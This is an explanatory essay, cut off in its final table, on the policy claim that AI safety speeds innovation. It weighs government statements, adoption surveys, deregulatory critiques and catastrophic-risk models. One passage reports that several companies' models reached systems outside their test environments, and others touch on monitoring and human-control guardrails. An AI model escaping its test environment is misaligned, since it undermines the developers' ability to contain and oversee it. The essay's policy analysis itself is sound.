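# The claim that AI safety enables innovation, and its critics

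## What the claim says and who has made it

Governments and AI companies often defend AI safety measures by arguing that the measures speed up AI. In the usual version, safety earns people's trust, trust leads them to use AI, and wider use brings more innovation. The claim is a response to the common complaint that safety rules hold the technology back. Some critics of the claim think the rules do slow innovation, and others think talk of growth distracts from the gravest dangers.

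In July 2023, Arati Prabhakar, then President Biden's chief science adviser, told a business conference in Utah that AI regulation was like "having brakes on a car". She argued that well-designed regulation "actually lets you go faster", because drivers who are sure of their control can drive faster. She was responding to the worry, described in Fortune's *The White House's top A.I. official says regulation won't give China advantages*, that rules would make America lose its race with China. In the same conversation, she said the country would get "the full power of what A.I. can bring" only once people trusted it. Her first argument is that developers will dare to go faster if they are able to stop, and her second is that the public will start using AI if it feels safe.

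The brakes are usually called guardrails, meaning the rules, tests and technical limits that keep AI systems from causing harm. Examples include a law that requires companies to report accidents and a pre-release test of whether a model will help someone build a biological weapon. Much of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, rather than older software that identifies cats in photographs or scores loan applications.

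"Safety" covers harms of very different sizes. Prabhakar's examples were biosecurity threats and police wrongly arresting a Black man because a facial recognition system could not read his face. The arrest is a grave injustice, but a biosecurity threat can be a catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, with human extinction as the extreme case. "Innovation" also has more than one meaning. It can mean adoption, as when a hospital starts to read X-rays with existing AI software, or development, as when a company trains a more capable model. A policy can speed up adoption while slowing development, or the reverse.

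### Three arguments

According to the trust argument, safety measures make AI less likely to do harm, so people come to trust it and use it more, and their use brings in money and ideas for new products. Any of these steps can fail. People may never hear of the safety measure, or may distrust AI for some other reason, such as fear for their jobs. They may also use AI without trusting it, because an employer tells them to or because it saves them an hour. If use rose just as quickly where safety was poor, the argument would be false. The argument is mainly about adoption, and applies to the development of more capable AI only through its last step. It also supports visible safety measures more than hidden ones. A laboratory's private test of a model's knowledge of pathogens may prevent a great deal of harm, but it wins no trust until somebody publicises it.

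The business argument is that customers prefer the safer product, so the company that offers it profits and its rivals have to follow. In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), the transcript of an event at the Washington think tank, the host, Gregory Allen, said that far fewer people would buy an electric car if it had a 10 percent chance of bursting into flames, and that he thought the same was true of AI. Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, makes the same argument from the seller's side.

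Allen's car is a favourable example because the buyer is also the person a fire would hurt. The argument fails when buyers cannot tell a safer model from a riskier one, when they choose on price and ability instead, or when the harm falls on someone else. Economists call harm to people other than the buyer and seller an externality, and the price does not reflect it. A model that helps a stranger make a pathogen may still serve its paying customers well. Allen's guest, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), pointed to a further incentive. If something goes wrong, she said, it "can be one of the biggest blockers to innovation." That is plausible, but such an accident hurts careful companies as well as the careless one, which weakens each company's own reason to pay for prevention. Like the trust argument, this one concerns the sale and use of existing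 AI, though the revenue may later pay for stronger models.

Prabhakar's brake analogy belongs to the control argument, the only one of the three that is directly about building more capable AI. According to this argument, developers who can detect trouble and stop will attempt things that would otherwise be reckless, and so make faster progress. This is true only if a lack of control is what holds developers back. A company already racing its rivals at full speed without such controls would not go faster with them. The argument also fails if the guardrails give no real control, since paperwork can delay a project without enabling anyone to stop a model that misbehaves. The analogy also obscures a difference between a driver, who operates her own brakes, and a developer whose work a regulator can stop.

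### Kelly's chain and the British plan

Kelly stated the trust argument most compactly. Her institute was part of the Commerce Department, tested frontier models and had no power to regulate; in June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At the July 2024 event, Allen mentioned the open letter calling for a pause in AI research and asked what she would tell people who think that safety means slowing down. Kelly replied, "Safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation." She added that "safe innovation" was also the declared goal of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Two weeks later she repeated the argument in an interview, Washington AI Network's *U.S. AI Safety Institute's Elizabeth Kelly on U.S. Leadership*, and tied it to her department's role of "driving and leading U.S. innovation".

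Kelly also gave reasons beyond this chain. When Allen asked why the government needed its own experts if companies already had reason to be safe, she cited the pace of progress, national security and the prevention of misuse. Her institute had just drafted guidance on the potential misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. She was therefore using an argument about customers' confidence to defend an institute that spent much of its time on dangers most customers would never face.

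The British government took up similar reasoning in January 2025, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). The entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote this growth plan at the request of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. In section 1.4, Clifford wrote that well-designed regulation and tools for checking AI systems "can fuel fast, wide and safe development and adoption of AI". This goes beyond Kelly's argument, which linked safety to innovation only through adoption.

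Clifford relies partly on the trust argument. He recommended support for AI assurance (independent checks that a system works as its maker claims) "to increase trust and adoption". He also argued that clear rules give businesses the confidence to invest, which fits none of the three arguments. That may well be true, but it is a point about legal certainty, and a clear rule can reassure investors without making anything safer. As evidence, Clifford cited two precedents from outside frontier AI. Regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products under a regulator's supervision, had helped financial technology start-ups, and Britain's cyber security industry had grown.

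Like Prabhakar, Clifford made his claim only for well-designed regulation. He warned that ineffective regulation could hold back AI adoption in fields such as medicine. He reminded regulators of their Growth Duty, a legal duty to take economic growth into account, and wanted each to publish a yearly report on how it had enabled AI-driven innovation. If that failed, he wanted ministers to consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance". Limiting the claim to well-designed regulation is reasonable, but it can make the claim impossible to refute if every rule that slows innovation is afterwards called badly designed. A fair test therefore has to identify the well-designed rules in advance.

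### Britain in 2026

A year later the framing was stronger. Clifford had written that regulation "can fuel" AI. DSIT's progress update, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026), called safe and trusted AI "a precondition for growth and public service transformation". It listed under that heading £240 million for the AI Security Institute (the UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the institute's tests of 30 frontier models. Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, wrote in her foreword that Britain would win only "if people have the confidence this technology is safe". To build that confidence, she next offered a unit to study AI's effect on work and a plan to train 10 million workers, neither of which makes a model safer. Kendall seems to have thought that the public's distrust was at least partly about livelihoods, a concern that safety tests cannot settle.

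Whether speakers used the framing then depended on the audience. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, left it out when he addressed start-up founders in February. His speech, *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum* (Narayan, 2026), focused on investment, ownership and national confidence. On safety, he cited the UK AISI's free software tools for testing models as an example of British open-source talent.

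In April, Kendall made a weaker claim to an audience of defence specialists than the one she had signed in January. "Safety and security isn't to stifle innovation or speed," Kendall (2026) said in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*; it was about "future proofing what we do". She denied that safety slows AI, without asserting that it speeds AI up. In the same speech she called a pause in AI a "double betrayal", of British talent and of British interests.

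By the autumn, Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, Narayan had moved to the Cabinet Office, and the growth argument no longer appeared in several prominent statements. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government's "overriding priority" was the safety and security of the British people, and gave no economic reason for it. He again put safety first at Imperial College London in October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), calling the public's safety his "non-negotiable priority". He cited Britain's appointment of four inspectors in 1833 to protect children in thousands of mills, and did not defend it on economic grounds. He concluded from it that the state must protect those harmed when technology shifts the balance of power.

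Burnham went further on 30 November. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he told a parliamentary committee that AI was advancing towards systems that could build themselves without human control, and he called this "a dangerous tipping point". He asked for international agreement on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
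- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

The last of these resembles the trust argument. Burnham said that AI could drive growth, but his reason for the guardrails was that humans must stay in control.

The Treasury, meanwhile, had kept the link between safety and innovation. On 24 October it announced new spending on AI security, including £165 million for biosecurity and £120 million for the UK AISI. *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) says the package "gives investors and innovators confidence to build here" and would help to drive adoption and "unlock growth". Narayan, quoted in the same announcement, talked about protecting people from biological threats.

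### The United States in 2026

American policy dropped Kelly's causal chain and treated innovation and security as separate goals. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarizes the order's policy as promoting AI innovation and security side by side, and does not suggest that one produces the other. The order addresses security because advanced models "introduce new national security considerations", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

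Trump credited private companies and light regulation for innovation, according to w.media's *Trump's Executive Order frames U.S. AI policy around deregulation, cybersecurity* (2026). The order set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government access to their most capable models. Passages quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* describe one aim of that access as "secure innovation" and rule out mandatory licensing. This is an altered form of the claim that safety enables innovation, since it pairs security with innovation but credits the absence of rules for speed.

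The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also appeals to trust ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI). Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. They declared each company responsible for developing its technology "safely and in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). That sentence makes no promise about adoption or innovation. The commitments that follow are about control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly on standards and accepted that laws might follow, but the accord creates no new regulatory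 requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Some of the executives came closer to stating the full argument. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned," as quoted in Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke of the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

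The signatories had a pressing reason to talk about trust. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Tech leaders sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their test environments, and that the White House meeting was a response to public fear of AI. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and predicted "unbelievable growth". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the technology "has very real risks". That same week, Basu adds, a leaked prospectus showed Anthropic warning prospective investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The accord gives trust as a reason for the controls and lists cyber, biological and chemical threats among the things to monitor, but it does not discuss how much harm they could do.

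Governments outside the two countries use related language. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement of 10 November, declares an ambition to lay "the necessary foundations for safe adoption". It pairs protecting citizens with creating an environment that favours research and innovation, and mostly treats them as two duties to carry out together.

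### Why officials choose the framing

Speakers tend to make this claim when someone accuses safety advocates of being hostile to technology. Prabhakar was answering critics who feared losing to China, and Kelly was answering a question about slowing down. Kendall made a weaker version of the claim in a speech that also attacked calls for a pause. The accusation has force in Britain as well as in Washington. In October 2026, PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported that Narayan was looking for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism". Officials can ask for a testing budget without sounding like doomers if they say that safety brings growth.

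The framing also suits departments whose job is growth. Kelly worked for the Commerce Department and said she saw its role as driving innovation. In Britain, the technology department and the Treasury made the argument in full, while the Cabinet Office and the Prime Minister's Office talked about protection and control. Events might explain some of that difference, since warnings about AI grew stronger during 2026. But the Treasury made its announcement twelve days after Narayan's speech at Imperial College and five weeks before Burnham's warning, and it concerned the same institute and many of the same threats. These few documents suggest, but cannot prove, that the choice of argument depends at least as much on who is speaking as on the danger.

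## Whether safety speeds adoption and pays

The claim that safety brings growth could be true even if officials may have had their own reasons for making it. The best case for it starts with technologies that the public rejected. Gilbert and Zandermann (2025) give two examples in *What the UK Thinks About AI*, a paper for the Tony Blair Institute (a think tank that wants Britain to adopt AI quickly). The market for genetically modified crops stayed small in many countries because people disliked them, and Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident of 2011. If the public could reject AI too, spending money early on safety is a cheap way to protect the whole industry.

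The German case is good evidence that an accident can end a technology's growth. The crops are weaker evidence for the trust argument, because many Europeans continued to distrust them even though the European Union put them through one of the strictest approval systems in the world.

### Trust and use

The polls seem to favour the trust argument. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study for the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems, and 70 percent thought regulation necessary, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*.

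Gilbert and Zandermann had Ipsos ask 3,727 British adults in May and June 2025 what kept people from using generative AI. The most common answer was lack of trust in its content (38 percent), ahead of privacy (32 percent) and ethics (28 percent). Only 15 percent mentioned cost. The paper also cites research by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute in which more than 70 percent of adults said stricter laws would make them more comfortable with AI.

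Yet people use AI without trusting it. In the Melbourne survey, 66 percent of respondents used it regularly. Even if everyone willing to trust AI was a regular user, at least 20 percent of respondents used it regularly without being willing to trust it. Many also relied on its output without checking it, which is how people treat a tool they trust, even if they say in a survey that they don't. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

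The barriers people name may not be what stops them from using AI. In the Ipsos survey, young adults cited distrust of AI content more often than older people did, yet they were also the most favourable to AI. Gilbert and Zandermann think young people know the technology's limits and work around them. People over 55 more often said they were not interested. Distrust was also common among people who used AI every week, so it was not keeping them from using AI, though it may limit what they use it for.

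In Elizabeth Kelly's account, trust leads to adoption, but adoption may also lead to trust. Among British workers who had not used generative AI in the past year, 56 percent saw it as a risk to society, against 26 percent of those who used it weekly at work. After allowing for age, income and education, Gilbert and Zandermann still found weekly users markedly more likely to see AI as an opportunity, but they concede that the relationship may be circular. These figures would look the same if adoption came first and trust followed, in which case free access and training might raise trust faster than safety testing would. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to improve the safety of a product, tell only some of its potential users, and see whether those people used it more.

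The growth that ministers promise depends even more on firms than on individuals, and firms that do not use AI seldom give distrust as the main reason. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* surveyed 3,500 British businesses with at least five employees by telephone in spring 2025. The newest official figures, from Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS), cover 38,637 businesses that responded in June 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports on a US Census Bureau survey that asked firms about AI between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 replied, roughly one in ten of those approached. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* gives firms' reasons for not using AI in that state, where the results closely track the national ones.

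| Survey | Firms asked about barriers | Most common reasons | Closest to distrust | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, spring 2025 | UK firms with 5 or more staff | No use for AI identified, 71%; limited skills, 60% | Ethical concerns, 22% | Unclear or uncertain, 28% |
| ONS, June 2026 | UK firms of all sizes | Lack of expertise, about 18% of firms with 100 to 249 staff; cost, 7% to 14% depending on size | Employees' concerns, less common | Less common |
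| US Census Bureau, from Smith | North Carolina firms with no plan to use AI in the next six months | Not applicable to the business, 63%; lack of knowledge, 22% | Privacy or security, 22% | No figure given |

The British pattern was already present in 2023, when 39 percent of firms had trouble finding a use for AI, 21 percent cited cost and 16 percent cited skills, according to ONS (2025). By June 2026, 41 percent of firms with ten or more employees reported no barrier. The share of these firms using AI had risen from about 12 percent to about 35 percent in less than three years.

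DSIT's figures imply that ethical concerns were a significant barrier for about 18 percent of all firms, compared with about 44 percent for lack of a use for AI. Few firms had ethical concerns, but 80 percent of those that did called them a significant barrier. That share was higher than for any other reason, which seems to help the trust argument. The concerns firms described were about lost jobs and biased hiring, and better testing could reduce only the bias.

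DSIT's researchers also interviewed 100 of the firms at greater length. Most said that doubts about trust had not stopped or delayed their adoption of AI. One exception was a transport business that tried AI cameras meant to spot people and moving objects around its trucks, found them unreliable and didn't install any more. A safer camera would have sold better, as the trust argument predicts. When asked what "safe" use of AI meant, firms talked about data security and having a person check the output, both of which a buyer can judge for itself.

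The trust argument is more convincing about how deeply firms use AI than about whether they use it at all. A business can let a chatbot draft an email without much trust, because somebody reads the email before it goes out, but letting software act by itself requires more. In DSIT's survey, 84 percent of firms using AI had people do at least some checking of its output, and only 7 percent used agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but deep use was still rare in June 2026, when the ONS found that only 10 percent of AI-using firms with ten or more employees used it extensively. Distrust may be part of the reason, alongside the shortage of skills.

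These surveys also cannot test the insurance version of the argument, because they cover present obstacles and AI has not yet had a disaster comparable to Fukushima. Low distrust among firms today would not protect the industry from a sudden political reaction after a disaster. That risk is a reason to prevent disasters even if safety measures attract no customers in the meantime.

### Whether customers pay for safety

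Anthropic is the natural test of the argument that safety pays. Former OpenAI employees founded it, partly because they thought OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety. In a 2026 interview at Stanford, a moderator asked co-founder Daniela Amodei whether safety and revenue were in tension. She replied, "It's actually really good for business to be safe" (The Stanford Daily, *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility*). She said most businesses are not looking for unsafe models.

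Some customers agree with her. In *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025), Nick Johnston, who runs technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, says that clients, especially those in finance and health care, pushed Salesforce towards Anthropic because they thought its model, Claude, was more secure. Kahn adds that independent safety benchmarks support their impression. Anthropic screens users' prompts for attempts to get around its guardrails, and also screens Claude's answers. A bank may want this screening to keep its secrets from leaking, but similar screening can also stop someone from getting instructions for a biological weapon. If so, the bank is helping to pay for a protection that it would never have bought by itself.

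Anthropic's sales have not suffered much from its heavy spending on safety, which counts against the view that such spending must ruin an AI company. By the summer of 2025 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses that build its models into their own products, at $3.1 billion against $2.9 billion. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, put the company's share of the business market at about a third, ahead of OpenAI's 25 percent; OpenAI disputes those figures. By February 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $14 billion a year and had grown about tenfold in each of the previous three years, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*.

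Showing that safety caused the sales is much harder. Kahn concludes that Claude won business customers "largely because it performs better than rivals" at tasks they care about, especially writing code. The design company Figma chose Claude for the code it produced. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched some office features to Claude because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better. The drug maker Novo Nordisk used a system built around Claude to cut the time needed to prepare clinical trial reports from at least 12 weeks to about 15 minutes. None of these customers gave safety as the reason. A clean test would compare two models of equal ability and price, one safer than the other, but no such pair has been on the market.

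The word "safety" also has a broader meaning in the sales pitch. Kate Jensen, who heads Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work, and summed up their question as "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" If safety means this, it is hard to distinguish from quality, and naturally it sells. The business argument is only interesting where safety and usefulness conflict, as when a company holds back a capable model or refuses a paying customer.

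Dario Amodei was less optimistic than his sister about those cases. In a February 2026 podcast interview, he said that Anthropic was under an "incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that "we make it even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. He had previously warned that a company that did not take part would lose and cease to exist.

Both siblings can be right. Up to a point, safety work may bring in more money than it costs, and a company will do that much out of self-interest. Beyond that point, each test or delay loses money. The protections that a bank asks for are probably profitable. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to delay its most capable model over cybersecurity concerns probably lost money, at least in the short run, because the model couldn't earn anything until customers could buy it. Daniela Amodei acknowledged at Stanford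 that the pace of deployment had become a new source of tension as models grew more capable.

Some customers want fewer guardrails, so a reputation for safety that reassures a hospital can lose a company a government contract. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's views already had critics in Washington, including David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who accused it of exaggerating threats to win rules that it could obey more easily than its rivals could.

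### The case for fewer rules

Sacks's complaint is part of a wider case against guardrails. Deregulators argue that new technology does the most good when people are free to build it, and that delaying a cure also harms people, even though nobody can name them. They also think that compliance favours large companies, which can afford lawyers, and that a country that slows itself down will lose to China.

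Vice President JD Vance made this case at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He told the other governments that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that when a big established company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

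Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, went further in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". His firm has since campaigned for what it calls "little tech", the start-ups that it says heavy rules would crush. It has a financial stake because it invests in such start-ups, but that does not make the point about compliance costs wrong.

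Like Arati Prabhakar with her example of brakes, OpenAI drew on the history of the car, but it reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its *Economic Blueprint* of January 2025 cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required a person to walk ahead of a self-propelled vehicle to warn other road users. According to OpenAI, Britain held its car industry back while America let its own flourish. However, Parliament wrote the act for steam-powered road engines, two decades before Karl Benz built his petrol car, and lifted the worst restrictions in 1896. The example is therefore better evidence against leaving old rules in place than against making new ones. OpenAI still wanted common-sense standards for AI, like those that drivers follow.

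The Commerce Department made the deregulatory case against Kelly's old institute, the US AISI, while turning it into CAISI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security" and said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The charge was odd because the institute had no power to regulate, although customers and courts can come to expect companies to follow voluntary standards. The department told the new center to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Despite Lutnick's criticism, the department also kept the old institute's voluntary testing of models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

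Deregulators have good evidence that rules can suppress new products. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and three co-authors studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018, and they estimated that it drove out about a third of the available apps. Launches of new apps fell by half. Many of the missing apps would have failed, but nobody can predict which new apps will succeed, so some of the missing ones must have been future successes. Using a model of the app market, the researchers calculated that the law would eventually reduce both app use and the value consumers get from apps by about a third.

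A defender of guardrails can reply that some of those apps depended on personal data that the law was meant to protect. Measuring lost use also leaves out the privacy that people gained. The GDPR reached every small developer who handled Europeans' data, whereas rules for frontier AI can be confined to a few very rich companies. California's AI law, which Anthropic endorsed, requires the builders of powerful models to disclose what they are doing to avert catastrophic risks. That requirement is unlikely to remove a third of the products from the market. Still, the GDPR result is a serious problem for anyone who says that the trust safety rules create makes up for their burdens, because on these estimates Europeans ended up using fewer apps under one of the world's strongest privacy laws.

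Comparisons between countries point weakly in the same direction. The ONS cites research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis which found that 43 percent of American workers and about 36 percent of British workers used AI in their jobs in early 2026. The rates were lower in France, Germany and Italy, which are subject to the EU's AI Act. But those countries also differ from America and Britain in language, industry and much else, so we cannot infer the Act's effect from the gap.

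The surveys of British firms give deregulators less support. Regulation was among the less common barriers in the ONS figures. In DSIT's survey, 28 percent of firms complained that regulation was "unclear or uncertain", not that there was too much of it. The share rose to 43 percent among firms planning to adopt AI. In the interviews, an architecture practice asked who would be liable for an AI tool's mistake in a building's design, and a retailer complained that there was hardly any regulation of AI at all. Repealing rules would not help either of them. However, these firms mostly buy AI rather than develop it, so the surveys cannot detect products that rules kept developers from building.

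The supporters' best evidence on this point is the sandbox, which Matt Clifford uses as an example in the Action Plan. Britain's financial regulator opened its sandbox for new financial products in 2016. In a study for the Bank for International Settlements, Giulio Cornelli and co-authors compared firms that entered it with similar firms that did not. The entrants raised about 15 percent more capital afterwards, and their chance of raising any capital rose by half. But the regulator chose which applicants to admit, so it may have picked firms that would have done well anyway, and this kind of comparison cannot fully rule that out.

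Even if the whole effect is real, it supports both camps, because a sandbox loosens rules as well as supervising firms. Cornelli and co-authors found signs that the sandbox helped by telling investors more about firms they could not easily judge and by reducing the cost and uncertainty of regulation. The first benefit is close to the trust argument, with investors in place of the public, and an AI developer might get the same benefit from a respected outside audit. The second fits the deregulators' long-standing argument.

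## The objection that catastrophic risk is played down

Unlike deregulators, who think the framing concedes too much to safety, other critics think it concedes too little. They may accept that trust helps to sell AI to banks, but they doubt that the same reasoning applies to preventing a catastrophe. They make four arguments, some stronger than others.

### Who pays for a catastrophe

A catastrophe is an unusually large externality, so customers who pay for reliable AI have little reason to pay to prevent one. Courts can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but a company can lose no more than it is worth. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If a company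 of Anthropic's size caused an equally costly pandemic, selling the whole company would pay for at most about 6 percent of the damage. Its shareholders would therefore have no financial reason to prevent harm beyond roughly the first trillion dollars.

The economist Li Gan modelled a related problem in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In the model, three laboratories race through the period in which AI takes over AI research, and each chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, but each counts only its own loss. In Gan's main scenario, the race takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that was best for all three, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent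 as inputs from another group's scenario, so they are not forecasts.

The externality is only part of the problem in this model, because the laboratories are also racing each other to a commercial prize. Gan removed the two causes one at a time, in both orders, and on average the contest explained 65 percent of the difference in risk. When he assumed a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the contest explained 44 percent. Making companies pay for all the harm they cause would therefore help, but would leave much of the pressure to race. The audits in the White House accord would also leave much of it, because each laboratory would still gain as much from speeding up. Even a rule that made every laboratory use a quarter of its computing power for safety would lower the risk only from 75 to about 54 percent. But Gan leaves revenue from customers out of the laboratories' payoffs, so the model cannot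 be used to judge whether customers would reward the safer laboratory.

The best reply is Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which argues that a careful company can lead its rivals to improve through a "Race to the Top". Rivals can copy safety methods once a company publishes them, and good practices attract good staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. This could lead companies to adopt some protections that no customer would pay for. But it works best for practices that recruits can see and admire. Amodei concedes that commercial pressure in the other direction is "very real", and the essay goes on to propose laws.

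### When growth and safety conflict

Suppose a minister justifies funding a testing institute by saying that safe AI will bring growth. If the institute then finds that a very profitable model should stay off the market, the same concern for growth gives the minister a reason to ignore the finding.

Britain may be an example. The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to pass binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. More than a year later it had not even published a consultation, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*, while Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, was telling business leaders how AI could cut red tape. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, complained that every delay "puts us all at risk". Ministers may have dropped the law because it no longer served growth, but governments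 delay bills for many reasons, and City AM thought uncertainty about regulation was itself holding back growth.

Companies face the conflict more directly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Nolan reports that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors continued. According to Quartz, the company also pointed to a political climate that favoured national competitiveness over precaution. This is good evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment, but weaker evidence against framing safety as an aid to innovation, because Anthropic had justified the original promise by the danger of the models and not by growth.

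Supporters of the framing can also reply that there can be more than one reason to invest in safety. A government can fund safety tests to protect the public and welcome any growth that follows, and protecting the public is still a reason if the growth doesn't come. Companies do sometimes accept delays for safety. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend), as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's share price proves little, but investors evidently did not panic at a six-week delay, though a two-year delay would be a harder test.

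### How speed can use up the safety gain

Arati Prabhakar said that brakes let a driver go faster, but going faster can also cancel the benefit of the brakes. Psychologists call it risk compensation when people take more risks because they are, or feel, better protected by a safety measure.

The classic study comes from Munich, where a taxi company had fitted some of its cabs with anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking under hard braking. Michael Aschenbrenner and Bernhard Biehl followed the fleet in the 1980s. Over three years it had 747 accidents, and the cabs with the new brakes had no fewer than the others. Observers posing as passengers found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took bends more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and merged less carefully. Accidents fell sharply in a fourth year, after the company started charging drivers for part of the repairs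 and threatening to dismiss those with bad records. The researchers attributed the drop to that change, which suggests that making drivers bear the cost of accidents can matter more than the equipment.

Later research on cars is more favorable to safety measures. In a 2009 study for the American road safety agency, Charles Kahane and Jennifer Dang found that anti-lock brakes prevented about 6 percent of all crashes involving cars and 8 percent of those involving light trucks, but made almost no net difference to fatal crashes. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that seat belt laws saved lives, with no significant sign that people drove worse when belted. Drivers often offset only part of the added protection by taking more risks, and sometimes none of it. This effect could be stronger in AI, though, because an ordinary driver gains only a few minutes by speeding, while an AI company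 that takes more risks might gain the lead in its industry.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states competing for the large prize of being the first to use a powerful technology, such as a new AI weapon. Each state can wait and learn more, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most capable version and run a greater risk of a disaster that harms both. Safety research lowers the risk of any given version, but it can also make a state more willing to use a more dangerous one.

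Suppose, using invented figures, that the weak version has a 1 percent chance of disaster and the strong version 10 percent, so a state uses the weak one. Research then cuts the strong version's risk to 5 percent. The state decides the strong version is now worth the risk and switches, which raises the danger from 1 percent to 5. If the research had cut the strong version's risk to 0.5 percent, the same switch would have made everyone safer. This is why Stafford and his co-authors find that safety improvements always reduce the total risk once the technology is safe enough. Bitter enemies reach that point sooner, because they will use the strong version even when it is less safe. In the model, modest safety improvements can increase the danger in a race, but that is not a reason to give up safety research.

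Compensation can cancel a reduction in risk per year while leaving the reduction per generation of models intact. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each new generation carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and that developers build two generations a year. If better safety work halves the risk per generation, and the confidence it creates doubles the pace, the annual risk stays at about 2 percent.

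| | 1% risk per step, two steps a year | 0.5% risk per step, four steps a year |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in one year | 2.0% | 2.0% |
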